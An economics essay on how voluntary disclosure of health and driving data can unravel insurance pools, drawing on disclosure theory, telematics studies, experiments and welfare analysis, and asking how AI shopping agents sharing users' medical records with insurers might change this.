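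Where several outcomes are possible, Bertomeu and colleagues expect the one with the least disclosure. They reason that people who would benefit from a more favorable reading of silence could propose it, and that the other side would find the proposal credible because exactly those people would make it. If this is right, higher disclosure costs always mean less disclosure. But it is hard to see how thousands of insurance applicants who have never met would make such a proposal. If everyone had begun disclosing while it was cheap, a new cost of $4,500 might not bring back the old pool of silent applicants.

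Whether people disclose also depends on what they have to prove. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) studies people who can pay to certify how recent their information is. In this model, any positive cost rules out full disclosure, because the difference between one age and the next shrinks as information gets older. Someone with a blood test from last week might pay to prove its date, but hardly anyone would pay to prove that a test was nine years old rather than ten.

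### When some people have never taken the test

So far we have assumed the insurer knows that everyone has a record to show. Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is harder to interpret if some people may have no evidence. In the condition above, their cost of disclosing is infinite.

Suppose that group membership can only be learned from a genetic test, and that half of each group has taken it. The 2,000 people who haven't taken it have nothing to show, and their average fair premium is $5,000. Among those who have, A, B and C disclose as before. The 500 tested members of D stay silent, and the insurer can't distinguish them from the untested. The no-disclosure price is therefore

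(2,000 × $5,000 + 500 × $11,000) ÷ 2,500 = $6,200

A tested member of D pays $4,800 less than if everyone had taken the test. The untested pay for this, at $1,200 each. How well D can hide depends on how many people have taken the test:

| Share of each group tested | No-disclosure price |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5,162 |
| 50% | $6,200 |
| 90% | $9,154 |
| 100% | $11,000 |

People who refuse on principle to share their data affect the price in the same way as people who have no data. If 10% of each group refused, the no-disclosure price would again be $9,154. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to American colleges, which found that women and African-American applicants were more likely to withhold SAT scores even when the scores were reasonably good. The researchers suggested that these applicants may have seen the test as unfair. Silence is weaker evidence of a bad result when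 some people with good results also stay silent.

Unfortunately for D, untested people have a good reason to take the test. When the no-disclosure price is $6,200, an untested person who takes it has an equal chance of paying $1,000, $3,000, $5,000 or $6,200. The average is $3,800, which is $2,400 less than they pay now. They can't pay more than they do now, because they can hide a bad result as long as the insurer doesn't ask or the law lets them keep it private. The first person to take the test would save only $1,500 on average, but this saving grows with each person who takes it, and approaches $6,000 when nearly everyone else has.

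Some people would still rather not know. In the study by Oster and colleagues, most people at risk of Huntington's disease didn't take the test. Cheap tests for common diseases are less frightening, and many people already have the results.

Applicants can't easily prove that they have no evidence, because a laboratory can't certify that no other laboratory has a result for them. Peppet thinks this uncertainty will do little to protect privacy, because insurers usually know what information their applicants have. That is true of smoking or diet, but an insurer often has no idea whether someone has taken a genetic test. If most applicants used agents with access to their medical files, an insurer might be more confident that a silent applicant had no favourable result, since the agent would probably have found one.

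### Whether insurers draw the right conclusion

Unraveling doesn't start if the other side doesn't notice what is missing. Peppet suggests that this is why most hospitals don't publish quality evaluations, since patients tend to assume that their own doctors are above average. Before a 1990 American law made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressing used them, but makers of fattier dressing often didn't. Mathios, who studied the change, argued that shoppers couldn't work out how fatty an unlabelled dressing was because fat content had no obvious upper limit. Buyers in laboratory experiments make similar mistakes.

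Insurers are less likely to be fooled, because working out what applicants haven't told them is a large part of their job. Even without a theory of disclosure, an insurer that tracks applicants who show data separately from those who don't will eventually see that the second group makes more claims, and it will raise that group's price. With critical-illness policies this could take many years, and the insurer may sell a lot of policies too cheaply in the meantime. An insurer that understands the argument will raise its price sooner.

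Which data help a buyer can also depend on the product. Some annuities cost less for people in bad health, so the sickest buyers would disclose first, and insurers would take silence as a sign of good health. This reverses the order of unraveling but doesn't prevent it.

### When one insurer sets the terms

Disclosure was worthwhile in the example because insurers competed. Suppose there is only one insurer and, as in the earlier example of adverse selection, people will pay at most 1.5 times their fair premium. If the insurer learns that someone belongs to A, it can charge $1,500. That person is then barely better off than without insurance, so they gain almost nothing by revealing their risk.

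Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, study a simpler version of this problem, in which the seller wants to know how much a buyer will pay and the buyer's risk doesn't matter. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and is worth anything from $0 to $100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. A seller who knows nothing more will charge $50. If buyers can only reveal their exact value or stay silent, disclosure never helps them, because the seller charges whatever they reveal. But they can benefit if they can prove that their value lies within a range. A buyer who proves that it is between $25 and $50 pays $25, and would otherwise have bought nothing. The range doesn't unravel, because the buyer at the bottom already pays $25 for a product worth $25 to them and couldn't get a lower price by revealing more.

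*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) extends this idea to a single insurer whose customers can make verified statements such as "my test is one of these results". Many outcomes are possible. In the best, customers do almost as well as if someone had chosen for them, in advance, how much the insurer should learn. In others, they have to disclose everything and may be worse off than under a ban on disclosure. The result requires many small risk groups, so it doesn't apply directly to an example with four large ones.

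Competition between insurers would break up these ranges, because the lowest-risk person in each range could get a better price from a rival by revealing more. A shopping agent makes this more likely because it compares insurers, which weakens any one insurer's power to set terms and brings the market closer to the conditions under which everyone discloses.

### Consent under pressure

Privacy law mostly tries to give people control over their data, for example by requiring companies to ask before they collect it. Peppet argues that control can't stop unraveling. Because people who control their records can share them, others can pay them to do so and penalise them if they refuse. Even perfectly informed consent doesn't change this.

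In 2011, Peppet described a "personal prospectus" of verified records from doctors, employers and banks that a person could share with a click. Such a thing hardly existed then, but a personal agent with access to its user's accounts is now quite close to it. Peppet expected easy sharing to make refusal look suspicious, and gives an example from a student looking for a job. A classmate was telling employers at interviews that she didn't plan to have children in the next five years. The student felt that she now had to say something similar, because employers might draw their own conclusions if she didn't.

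C is in much the same position. If an agent asks a member of C for permission to send their records, they can refuse, and nobody has lied to or threatened them. But at the start they could keep their records private and still pay a $5,000 premium, and A and B have taken that option away without asking them. A consent screen can't restore that option and can only record that C preferred to pay $5,000 rather than $8,000.

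Peppet admits that the harm is hard to define exactly. One could reply that high-risk people have no right to hide among low-risk people, who then pay the difference. That is a serious objection to D's complaint about the price, but it doesn't apply to C, who was paying a fair premium all along and wanted only to keep a medical record private.

How much this matters depends partly on how much people value their privacy. Cooper (2023), in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, asks why companies so rarely advertise how they treat their customers' data. By the logic of unraveling, the company with the best practices should publicise them, then the second best, until customers distrust any company that keeps quiet. Apple and the search engine DuckDuckGo advertise their privacy practices, but few others do.

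Cooper sees two main explanations. Customers may not care enough to reward good practices, or they may care but have no way to check a company's promises. The two are hard to tell apart because both lead to silence. Cooper leans towards the first explanation where privacy has a price, citing a survey experiment in which Americans would pay an average of only $1.82 a month to avoid location tracking. If people felt the same about medical records, C would readily disclose to save $3,000. But genetic results are more sensitive than a phone's location and also reveal something about relatives, so that figure may be a poor guide.

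Both explanations also apply to the companies that make shopping agents. An insurer with trained underwriters will notice when an applicant leaves something out, but most users won't notice what is missing from a privacy policy. Peppet expected that firms would be able to unravel their customers' privacy but customers would be unable to do the same to firms. An agent could help by reading the policies for its user and assuming the worst about any company that doesn't explain what it does with medical records, though it would have to apply the same standard to its own developer.

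## Whether volunteered data breaks up real insurance pools

American car insurers have for years offered discounts to drivers who let them record how they drive, but most drivers still don't share their data. If disclosure had unraveled here as the theory predicts, nearly all of them would be sharing it by now.

### One insurer's monitoring programme

In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied the first major programme of this kind in the United States. They used one insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, and worked out what the insurer's five main competitors in each state would have charged each driver.

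Only new customers could join, and they chose just before seeing their prices whether to plug a small device into the car for up to six months. The insurer told them that it would look at mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, but not exactly how these would affect the price. Drivers who joined got an immediate discount, averaging 4.6% in the sample used for the model. After 100 to 150 days of driving, they received a score that adjusted their later premiums. The adjustment averaged a 7% discount, though a bad score could raise the price.

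Between 10% and 20% of drivers completed the programme, depending on the state and year. In the three Midwestern states that Jin and Vasserman used for their model, 15.3% of eligible drivers did. Of the drivers who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect.

People drove more safely while the device was in the car. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers as a control group, and estimated that a full six months of monitoring would cut claims by about 30%. This effect ended when the monitoring did, but drivers who had completed the programme still made 22% fewer claims over the next six months than those who had never joined, so the programme had attracted safer drivers. Claims also varied with drivers' scores. Compared with unmonitored drivers,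 the best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims and the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more.

The worst-scoring fifth would not have shared their data if they had known how they would score. Many drivers didn't know, and many safe drivers never joined, so not sharing data was weak evidence of high risk. If 15.3% of drivers share data and make 22% fewer claims than the rest, the rest make only about 3.5% more claims than the overall average. In the four-group example, by contrast, the no-disclosure price rises by 60% in the first round.

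The insurer didn't charge unmonitored drivers anything extra. It left its ordinary prices unchanged when it introduced the programme.

### Why the unmonitored pool held together

To explain this, Jin and Vasserman built a model in which drivers know their own risk and choose an insurer, an amount of cover and whether to accept monitoring. Each option has a cost, made up of the premium, any accident costs above the cover limit, the premium at renewal, and the money value of whatever the driver finds unpleasant about the choice. If h is the resulting change in the driver's money over a year, the option is worth approximately

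E[h] − (γ ÷ 2) × E[h²]

where γ measures how much the driver dislikes risk. Apart from a random element, drivers choose the option with the highest value. Jin and Vasserman then looked for the parameters that best reproduced the real drivers' choices.

The study found that drivers treated any change to their policy as if it cost them $134. The average driver also passed up $284 a year by not switching to another insurer, and would let an insurer monitor their driving only for an expected gain of at least $93, or 12% of a year's premium. Riskier drivers disliked monitoring more, so the group that joined was even safer.

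The $93 is what remains after the model accounts for the financial gains and risks of joining. It could reflect a wish for privacy, the effort of driving carefully or the bother of installing the device. Some drivers may also have misjudged what they stood to gain, and the data can't separate these explanations.

The insurer could have pushed more drivers into monitoring by charging extra to those who declined it. In the model, however, the most profitable pricing combines a surcharge of only 2.7% with a 22.1% discount for joining, which would raise the monitored share of the whole market from 3.0% to 4.4%. A larger surcharge would mostly drive customers to rival insurers, which couldn't see anyone's score and still offered the old pooled prices. In the Grossman–Milgrom argument, competition helps disclosure unravel the pool because people can show the same evidence to every insurer. Here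 only one insurer had the evidence, so competition protected drivers who declined monitoring.

This explanation is less certain than the low take-up itself. The insurer also kept its prices flat to appease regulators who disliked any increase, and the model holds rivals' ordinary prices fixed. Jin and Vasserman don't mention unraveling in the abstract now on the National Bureau of Economic Research website. They say only that frictions forced the insurer to offer large discounts and made it less profitable to exploit the data later.

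In an earlier draft, when Jin and Vasserman (2019) removed the distaste for monitoring from their model and kept all prices fixed, 61.3% of the insurer's customers, or 16.2% of the whole market, accepted monitoring. They wrote that the unmonitored pools might then unravel as insurers adjusted their prices. But 61.3% is far higher than any rate they observed, and in 2021 they were wary of extrapolating to much higher rates of monitoring because drivers who refuse it may be less able to change how they drive.

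### Take-up and prices since then

More recent figures show slow growth. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025), 13.2% of car policies at 16 insurers with telematics programmes, which record driving data, were enrolled in 2023, up from 9.5% in 2021. Nationally, J.D. Power (2022) put participation at 16% of car insurance customers, twice the share in 2016. In Britain, only 2.8% of people aged 25 and over had a pay-as-you-go or usage-based policy in 2024, though Life Insurance International reports that the share was much higher among younger drivers.

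Sharing data doesn't reliably lower the price. In Maryland in 2023, the data made 31% of enrolled policies cheaper at renewal and 24% more expensive. The other 45% didn't change in price, although some of these hadn't yet come up for renewal. The regulator's report doesn't give the average size of the increases and decreases, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked the regulator to collect those figures.

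It is much harder to find out what has happened to drivers who refuse. Maryland insurers can't require monitoring, and if one driver on a shared policy declines, most insurers give that driver a neutral score. But an insurer can penalise drivers who refuse without calling it a surcharge, by raising its ordinary price and offering a bigger discount to those who share. The insurers' trade body APCIA (2025) says that drivers who leave a programme often lose an enrolment discount, and wants Maryland's regulator to confirm that this doesn't require a formal notice of a premium increase. The regulator's *Proposed Bulletin Clarification of Requirements for Insurers Use of Telematics Programs* says that removing a discount does require one. Checking whether refusing has become more expensive would require tracking the ordinary price over time for drivers with the same risk, and none of these organisations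 has published that data.

### Laboratory experiments and wellness programmes

Laboratory experiments can leave out many of the frictions in real markets, such as the trouble of switching insurers. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), in *Privacy Concerns, Voluntary Disclosure of Information, and Unraveling*, had participants play workers who could pay to reveal how productive they were. Disclosure often unraveled the pool of silent workers, but less than the theory predicts, and the less productive workers in particular stayed silent when revealing would have earned them more. Participants also revealed less when the experimenters described the information as the worker's health rather than in neutral terms.

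In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested how people interpret silence. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1, but players showed high numbers and often hid low ones, and many guessers guessed too high when shown nothing. Guessers became more sceptical after repeated feedback, which insurers get from claims.

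For health data, the closest real programmes are those that reward exercise. The American life insurer John Hancock has one called Vitality, but there seem to be no public figures on whether it has changed the price for customers who share nothing. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) has better evidence on who joins, from a wellness programme offered to a random selection of nearly 5,000 university employees. Those who took part had already spent less on medical care in the year before it began, so joining was a sign of lower risk, as in the car study, but here the programme itself had no significant effect on spending.

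### Which frictions an agent would remove

Nobody seems to have tested what happens when AI agents decide whether to send their users' data to an insurer. What follows is inference from the evidence above.

An agent would remove most of the effort of sharing data. Monitored drivers had to install a device and drive carefully for months, while a medical record usually exists already and an agent can send it in seconds. Drivers also seem to like using ready-made data. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a survey in which 52.1% said they would use an existing driving score to get a price, but the figure covers only people who liked a driving app and were open to switching insurers.

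Agents would also reduce inattention, because they can compare prices at every renewal. In 2025, 57% of American car insurance customers shopped around and about 30% of those switched, according to Insurance Journal (2026), so roughly five in six kept their insurer. More frequent comparison would help users with good data find an insurer that rewards it, and help users who withhold data leave an insurer that penalises them. The second effect may not last, because adverse selection would push up prices at insurers that don't ask for the data.

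The biggest change may come from people learning whether their data would help them before they share it. An agent could estimate the likely price before sending anything, much as the grace period let drivers see their expected discount and withdraw. Suppose the worst-scoring fifth of monitored drivers had known their scores and stayed out. The other four-fifths made a little under 40% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, compared with 22% fewer for the whole monitored group. Insurers could then offer larger discounts for sharing, and the pool of drivers who don't share would contain more of the high-risk ones.

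Agents would also correct users' mistakes about withholding data. Many of the less productive workers in the experiment may not have thought through what would happen after the most productive had revealed themselves. An agent for someone in group C would only have to notice that the no-disclosure price had risen to $8,000, without having to predict the rise.

Distaste for tracking would mostly remain. Lin distinguishes between people who value privacy for its own sake and people who want to hide a bad risk. An agent would hide bad risks more consistently than its user, since it could withhold exactly the records that would raise the price. It can't talk users out of valuing privacy, though they may object less to tracking that happens in the background. People who refuse to connect their records to an AI system at all would disclose nothing even if their health is excellent, which would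 help D.

Agents would also add some obstacles to sharing data. Users may worry that the agent will send the wrong file or more than the insurer needs, and asking them to approve each disclosure gives them a chance to refuse. Some insurers may not accept records from agents.

In the driving programme, the insurer kept the scores to itself. Health data would lack that protection, because a user can show a laboratory report to every insurer in the market. Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that forced the insurer to share its scores with rivals. In the simulation, the rivals offered safe drivers better prices, so the insurer had less reason to pay for monitoring. It cut the discount for joining from 22.1% to 8.3%, and the monitored share of the market fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Sharing blood test results wouldn't limit disclosure in this way, because no insurer has to pay to create a test that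 is already in the user's files.

The driving programme is weak evidence that pools will survive once agents handle health data, because agents would reduce several of the frictions that probably kept its pool from breaking up.

### What an insurer can learn without being told

An agent may also reveal things unintentionally. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had one language model shop for wireless headphones in a conversation with another that acted as the seller. Some buyer agents received a description of the customer but no budget. One such customer was a consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product. Other agents received only a maximum budget and were told to keep it secret. The intended budgets ranged from $50 to $500. A third model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

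| Instructions to the buyer agent | Rise in the estimate per extra $100 of intended budget | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the customer | $100 | $48 |
| Secret budget | $21 | $92 |

Agents with a secret budget revealed less because they shopped in much the same way whatever the figure was, while agents with a description asked the questions such a customer would ask. Even when Alavi and Nozari deleted every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $93 per $100. They conclude that telling an agent to be discreet can't solve the problem. They propose, among other measures, an intermediary between agent and seller that hides who the customer is.

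The experiment had no real customers. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a particular budget, so the third model only had to recover that budget. Real people's budgets fit their descriptions less neatly. American car insurers also can't freely charge whatever a customer is willing to pay, and Jin and Vasserman note that 15 states explicitly forbid the practice.

With life or critical-illness insurance, the greater worry is that an agent's conversation with an insurer reveals something about the user's health. If the agent asks several questions about how a policy treats hereditary breast cancer, the insurer could guess why. The agent could reduce this risk by filling in a standard form or asking the same questions for every user.

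An insurer may also know more than the user about what the user's data means. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) is named for this reversal of the usual assumption that buyers know their risk better than insurers do. In the paper's model, a buyer knows whether their habits are healthy. Nobody can directly observe whether the buyer has a physical vulnerability, but the insurer has studied many people and knows how often the vulnerability accompanies those habits.

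Suppose that half of all buyers have healthy habits and half are vulnerable. A buyer with healthy habits has a fair premium of $1,000, or $9,000 if vulnerable. For a buyer with unhealthy habits, the figures are $3,000 and $11,000. What healthy habits say about someone's risk then depends on how many people with those habits are vulnerable:

| Vulnerable, among people with healthy habits | Vulnerable, among people with unhealthy habits | Fair premium, healthy habits | Fair premium, unhealthy habits |
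|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 75% | 25% | $7,000 | $5,000 |

Only the insurer knows which row is true. In the last row, evidence of healthy habits indicates higher risk, perhaps because people with sick relatives take more care of themselves. An agent that sent in its user's exercise record would then raise the user's premium.

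Brunnermeier and colleagues mostly study a single insurer that decides in advance what to offer in each case. If it tailors its policies closely to the true row, buyers can work out the row from the offer. Offering the same policy in several rows hides which one is true, but then the insurer can't tailor the price. The most profitable plan combines the two approaches. The insurer makes the same offer across a range of cases, which leaves buyers believing, on average, that their habits are unrelated to their risk, as in the $6,000 row, so what they know about themselves is of no use to them. In the remaining cases, the insurer reveals the truth and screens buyers with a menu of policies.

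The insurer earns substantially more from buyers who don't draw the right conclusions from its offers, especially if they believe whatever it tells them. Competition from insurers without the same data helps buyers and raises total welfare. Forcing the insurer to publish what it knows also helps buyers but lowers total welfare in the model.

An agent that sees only one user's file can't tell which row applies. Medical research would help, and a developer with access to many users' records might be able to estimate the pattern itself. Otherwise, the agent could ask the insurer to commit to a price for each possible result before revealing any of the results.

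## Who gains and who loses when everyone discloses

Suppose agents remove the frictions and everyone pays their own fair premium: $1,000 for A, $3,000 for B, $5,000 for C and $11,000 for D. D now pays far more than anyone else, but whether disclosure has hurt D depends on what D was paying before.

### What disclosure replaces

If all four groups were in the pool at $5,000, disclosure costs each member of D $6,000. But if hidden information had already driven the other groups out, or insurers had separated the groups with a menu of policies, D was already paying $11,000. Disclosure then changes nothing for D and gives the others full cover at a fair price.

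| Market before disclosure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one pool at $5,000 | +$4,000 | +$2,000 | $0 | −$6,000 |
| C and D in a pool at $8,000, A and B uninsured | +$600 | +$1,800 | +$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| D insured alone at $11,000, the others uninsured | +$500 | +$1,500 | +$2,500 | $0 |
| A menu that separates all four groups | about +$410 | about +$900 | about +$1,000 | $0 |

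People who were uninsured gain the difference between the most they would pay for cover and their fair premium. The assumed maximum is 1.6 times the fair premium in the second row and 1.5 times in the third. The last row uses the logarithmic utility and $150,000 of wealth from the earlier screening example. Because the menu has to separate four groups, it can offer only about $34,000 of cover to C, $23,000 to B and $14,400 to A.

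In the first row, the gains and losses cancel out because the same people make the same claims and pay the same total. The other rows show a net gain because some people can now buy cover that is worth more to them than it costs. In the third row, that gain recovers the whole $4.5 million that people lost when the pool collapsed, and nobody is made worse off.

People who disagree about disclosure may therefore just have different rows of the table in mind. For critical-illness insurance, the first row is probably the closest to today's market, at least for genetic risk, because few people know their polygenic scores. But the estimates by Azevedo and colleagues suggest that lower rows could describe the market better as the scores improve and more people learn theirs. So the pool may not stay intact for long, whatever agents disclose.

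### Three complaints about disclosure

Suppose, though, that the pool was intact. One complaint is that disclosure moves money from D to A and B. Another is that people who don't yet know their group lose protection against turning out to be in D. A third is that some members of D may not be able to afford insurance at all. People often confuse these complaints, but each needs different evidence.

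Someone who thinks A and B never owed D that money will see nothing wrong with the transfer. The loss of protection is harder to dismiss, because it harms even people who later turn out to be in A.

A premium can be fair in the economist's sense and still be more than a person can pay. Posey and Thistle (2021), in *Genetic Testing and Genetic Discrimination*, model what happens when a bad test result makes the fair premium unaffordable. In their model, the value people place on money can change when they fall ill, and some people will turn down even a fair premium if their chance of illness is above a certain threshold. Keeping everyone insured then requires low-risk people to subsidise high-risk people. If half of group D dropped out at $11,000, the other groups would be unaffected, but 55 of the 200 expected claims would fall on people with no insurance.

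### When people would pay not to know

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that accurate information can make a whole community worse off even if it is free. In the paper's main example, people own claims to corn that pay out differently depending on next year's conditions. If someone announces those conditions before anyone has traded, people who happen to hold the right claims become richer and the others become poorer. Nobody can share the risk any more, because the outcome is known. People who dislike risk would therefore pay to prevent the announcement. This loss from early disclosure is now called the Hirshleifer effect.

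In the insurance example, take someone with $30,000 and logarithmic utility who has an equal chance of belonging to each group. In the pool they pay $5,000 and have $25,000 left for certain. If everyone discloses, they will have $29,000, $27,000, $25,000 or $19,000 left. The average is still $25,000, but the expected utility is

¼ × [ln(29,000) + ln(27,000) + ln(25,000) + ln(19,000)] = ln(24,695)

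A lottery over the four premiums is therefore as good for the person as having $24,695 for certain, about $305 less than they have in the pool. They are fully insured against illness either way, but they have lost their insurance against a high premium. Nobody else gains the $305.

The loss depends heavily on wealth. It is about $49 for someone with $150,000 and about $946 for someone with $15,000. The highest premium would take most of what the poorer person owns.

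Hirshleifer also found that information does no harm of this kind if people have already made the trades they want before it arrives, and thought this the more realistic case. In insurance, that means buying a policy at a fixed price before learning which group you are in. The Hirshleifer effect is therefore mainly a problem for people who haven't bought yet, or whose insurer can change the price at renewal. It is a reason for people to agree on rules before they learn their groups, but it gives someone who already knows they are in A no reason to stay silent, because they no longer face uncertainty about their group.

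Hirshleifer's other main point is that information can be very valuable to one person but worthless to the community. Someone who alone knows next year's conditions can make a large profit by trading with people who don't, but if everyone knows, prices adjust and the community has no more corn than before. Similarly, the first agent to disclose for a member of A saves its user $4,000, but if every agent discloses, the four groups together save nothing.

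### A lifetime of changing premiums

Health changes over time, so people who buy insurance every year face this lottery repeatedly. They bear what economists call reclassification risk, the risk that new information about their health will raise their future premiums. Pricing by health increases this risk but reduces adverse selection. *Equilibria in Health Exchanges* (Handel, Hendel and Whinston, 2015) estimates which effect is larger.

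They used three years of insurance choices and medical claims from the employees of a large American company to estimate people's health risks and how much they disliked risk. Then they simulated a market in which everyone has to buy one of two health plans, one covering about 90% of medical costs and the other about 60%.

When insurers had to charge everyone the same price for a given plan, healthier people chose the less generous one. This pushed up the price of the 90% plan until everyone bought the 60% plan, for $4,051 a year. Adverse selection therefore cost a person with typical risk aversion $619 a year, which is what they would have paid to be able to buy the 90% plan at its average cost.

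Handel and colleagues then let insurers sort people into four equal groups by health. About 35% of the healthiest group now bought the better plan. But the 60% plan cost $289 in the healthiest group, $1,467 and $4,577 in the middle two, and $9,802 in the sickest. Even allowing for the better cover that some people get, a 25-year-old who didn't know how their health would develop would have paid $3,082 a year until 65 to return to a single price. That is five times the cost of adverse selection and about half of average medical spending.

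Finer pricing increased the annual loss to $5,357 with ten groups and $11,578 with fifty. Handel and colleagues warn that their model can give implausibly large figures when the possible losses are this big, so these two numbers are much less reliable than the $3,082.

Even the $3,082 depends on how much people dislike risk. In the four-group example, someone with logarithmic utility would give up $305 to avoid the lottery over premiums, while someone with the risk aversion that Handel and colleagues treat as typical would give up about $2,880. Their own estimate for four health groups fell to $2,220 when they assumed half as much risk aversion.

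Pricing by health has an advantage for people who can't borrow, because it makes insurance cheap when they are young and usually earn less. Managers at the company, whose pay rose steeply with age, would have been $886 a year better off with four-group pricing, while other employees would have lost $1,821. But the managers' gain disappears if insurers can also charge by age, as they can in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, because young people then get low premiums anyway. In a simpler version of the model, where everyone earned a steady income and could save and borrow freely, the annual cost of adverse selection was $269 and the loss from four-group pricing was $1,540.

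These results come from one employer's workforce and from one-year policies. In the critical-illness example, each buyer pays once, at the start, so reclassification risk ends when they buy. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against using volunteered data to reprice health insurance every year than against using it once to price a long policy.

### How much of the loss insurance pays for

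Economists usually treat adverse selection as a failure because fewer people end up insured. The actuary Guy Thomas thinks a better measure is the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for, which he calls loss coverage. Thomas (2017), in *Insurance and adverse selection*, illustrates it with ten people who would all lose the same amount, eight with a 1% risk and two with a 4% risk. In the table, the premium is a percentage of the sum insured, and the last row is an extreme case in which every low-risk person has dropped out.

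| Pricing | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Average premium | Losses insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person pays for their own risk | 4 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 1.6% | 50% |
| One price, some adverse selection | 1 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 3% | 56% |
| One price, severe adverse selection | 0 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 4% | 25% |

With one price and some adverse selection, only three people have insurance instead of five, and they pay more on average. But two of the three are the ones most likely to need it, so insurance covers a larger share of the losses. Thomas stresses that only moderate adverse selection helps.

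The four-group example gives the opposite result. Everyone in it will buy at a fair premium, so when people pay for their own risk, insurance covers all 200 expected claims. When the pool collapses and leaves only group D, insurance covers 110 of them, or 55%. The results differ because half of Thomas's population doesn't buy even at a fair price. His assumption is closer to real critical-illness insurance, which most people in Britain don't have.

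Which result is right for a given market depends largely on how many people give up insurance when its price rises. Chatterjee, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *When is utilitarian welfare higher under insurance risk pooling?*, compare charging everyone a single price with pricing fully by risk, from the point of view of someone who has an equal chance of being anyone in the population. In the simplest version of their model, a single price is better whenever the elasticity of demand is less than 1, meaning a 1% price rise makes fewer than 1% of buyers drop their insurance. The US estimates they collected include 0.66 for term life insurance, 0.71 to 0.92 for whole life and no more than 0.2 for health insurance. They give none for critical-illness cover.

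Those estimates support pooling, but the model assumes that insurers offer only one level of cover and that premiums are small compared with people's wealth. For many people in D, $11,000 isn't small. The estimates also predate AI shopping agents, which could make buyers much more sensitive to price, perhaps enough to push the elasticity above 1. In that case the pool would lose much of the advantage that Thomas and Chatterjee and colleagues claim for it.

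### Using the data to prevent illness

Information can also reduce the losses themselves. Hirshleifer acknowledged that if people can use an announcement to make better investments, the gain might outweigh the extra risk the announcement creates. Health data can bring a similar gain if people use it to prevent illness.

Suppose a $1,000 treatment would cut D's risk from 11% to 8% and do nothing for the other groups. An insurer that can't tell the groups apart would have to treat everyone, spending $4,000 for every $3,000 it saved. If it knows who is in D, it can treat only them, and D's premium falls to $9,000 with the treatment included. Each member of D then pays $4,000 more than in the intact pool, instead of $6,000 more.

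But if the insurer treated only group D and still charged everyone the same price, that price would be $4,500, and all four groups would pay less than they did at the start. Prevention requires someone to know who is at risk, but it doesn't require charging the people at risk a higher premium. Often the insurer doesn't need to know who they are either, because an agent that finds a worrying result in its user's files can suggest that the user see a doctor.

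Insurers have a reason to pay for prevention because it reduces their claims. But Chan (2026), in *Risk Design*, points out that the plan with the best prevention may attract the people most likely to need it. Competing insurers may then have to offer weaker prevention, stop separating customers by risk, or subsidise high-risk ones. Chan finds that adverse selection discourages prevention only when high-risk people value it more than others do. Chan also finds that insurers may provide more prevention when they offer broader cover, since they keep more of the savings. If patients can't buy the missing services themselves, more people suffer preventable losses. By this logic, disclosure could help, because an insurer that can charge high-risk customers a fair premium for their risk has less reason to avoid attracting them.

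Frequent repricing may undo some of that benefit. *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals*, a second paper by Chan (2026), covers the payments that compensate health plans for enrolling sicker people. Chan argues that recalculating people's risk every year can act as a tax on prevention, because a plan that keeps its members healthy would receive less for them the following year.

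Charging people for their own risk can also encourage them to take fewer risks. The monitored drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study drove more safely while the device was in the car. People can't change their genes to get a lower premium, though a bad genetic test result might persuade some to give up smoking. In Wisconsin School of Business' *The Crystal Ball Paradox*, Sydnor, a professor who studies insurance, thinks customers and society benefit most when insurers invest in reducing or covering risk, and much less when they invest in picking out the best customers.

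### Whether A and B owe D the money

The remaining complaint is about the transfer itself. The insurance industry's usual standard is actuarial fairness. *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?* (Landes, 2015) describes this as the principle that premiums should match each buyer's expected losses as closely as possible. The rival principle is solidarity, under which low-risk people help pay for high-risk people because nobody should have to pay for bad luck.

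*Premium Justice*, a law-review article, defends actuarial fairness, the principle of charging people according to their risk, by comparing what each person gains from being insured. In its example, Charles has a genetic disease and expects $5,000 of medical costs this year, while David expects $3,500. Each is willing to pay up to 25% more than his expected costs for insurance. If both pay $4,250, Charles is $2,000 better off than without insurance and David only $125. If each instead pays his own expected costs, the gains are $1,250 and $875. The article argues that because insurance only works if both take part, they should share its benefits as equally as possible, and risk-based prices come closer to this than a single price.

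The argument is even stronger in the four-group example, if people will pay up to 1.5 times their fair premium:

| Group | Most they would pay | Gain from insurance at $5,000 | Gain at their own fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,500 | −$3,500 | $500 |
| B | $4,500 | −$500 | $1,500 |
| C | $7,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| D | $16,500 | $11,500 | $5,500 |

At $5,000, A and B would be better off with no insurance. According to the article, society may owe something to people with bad genes, but insurance prices are the wrong way to pay it. It is hard to see why the cost should fall only on people who want a critical-illness policy. A cleaner in group A would subsidise a banker in group D, while a healthy millionaire without a policy would contribute nothing.

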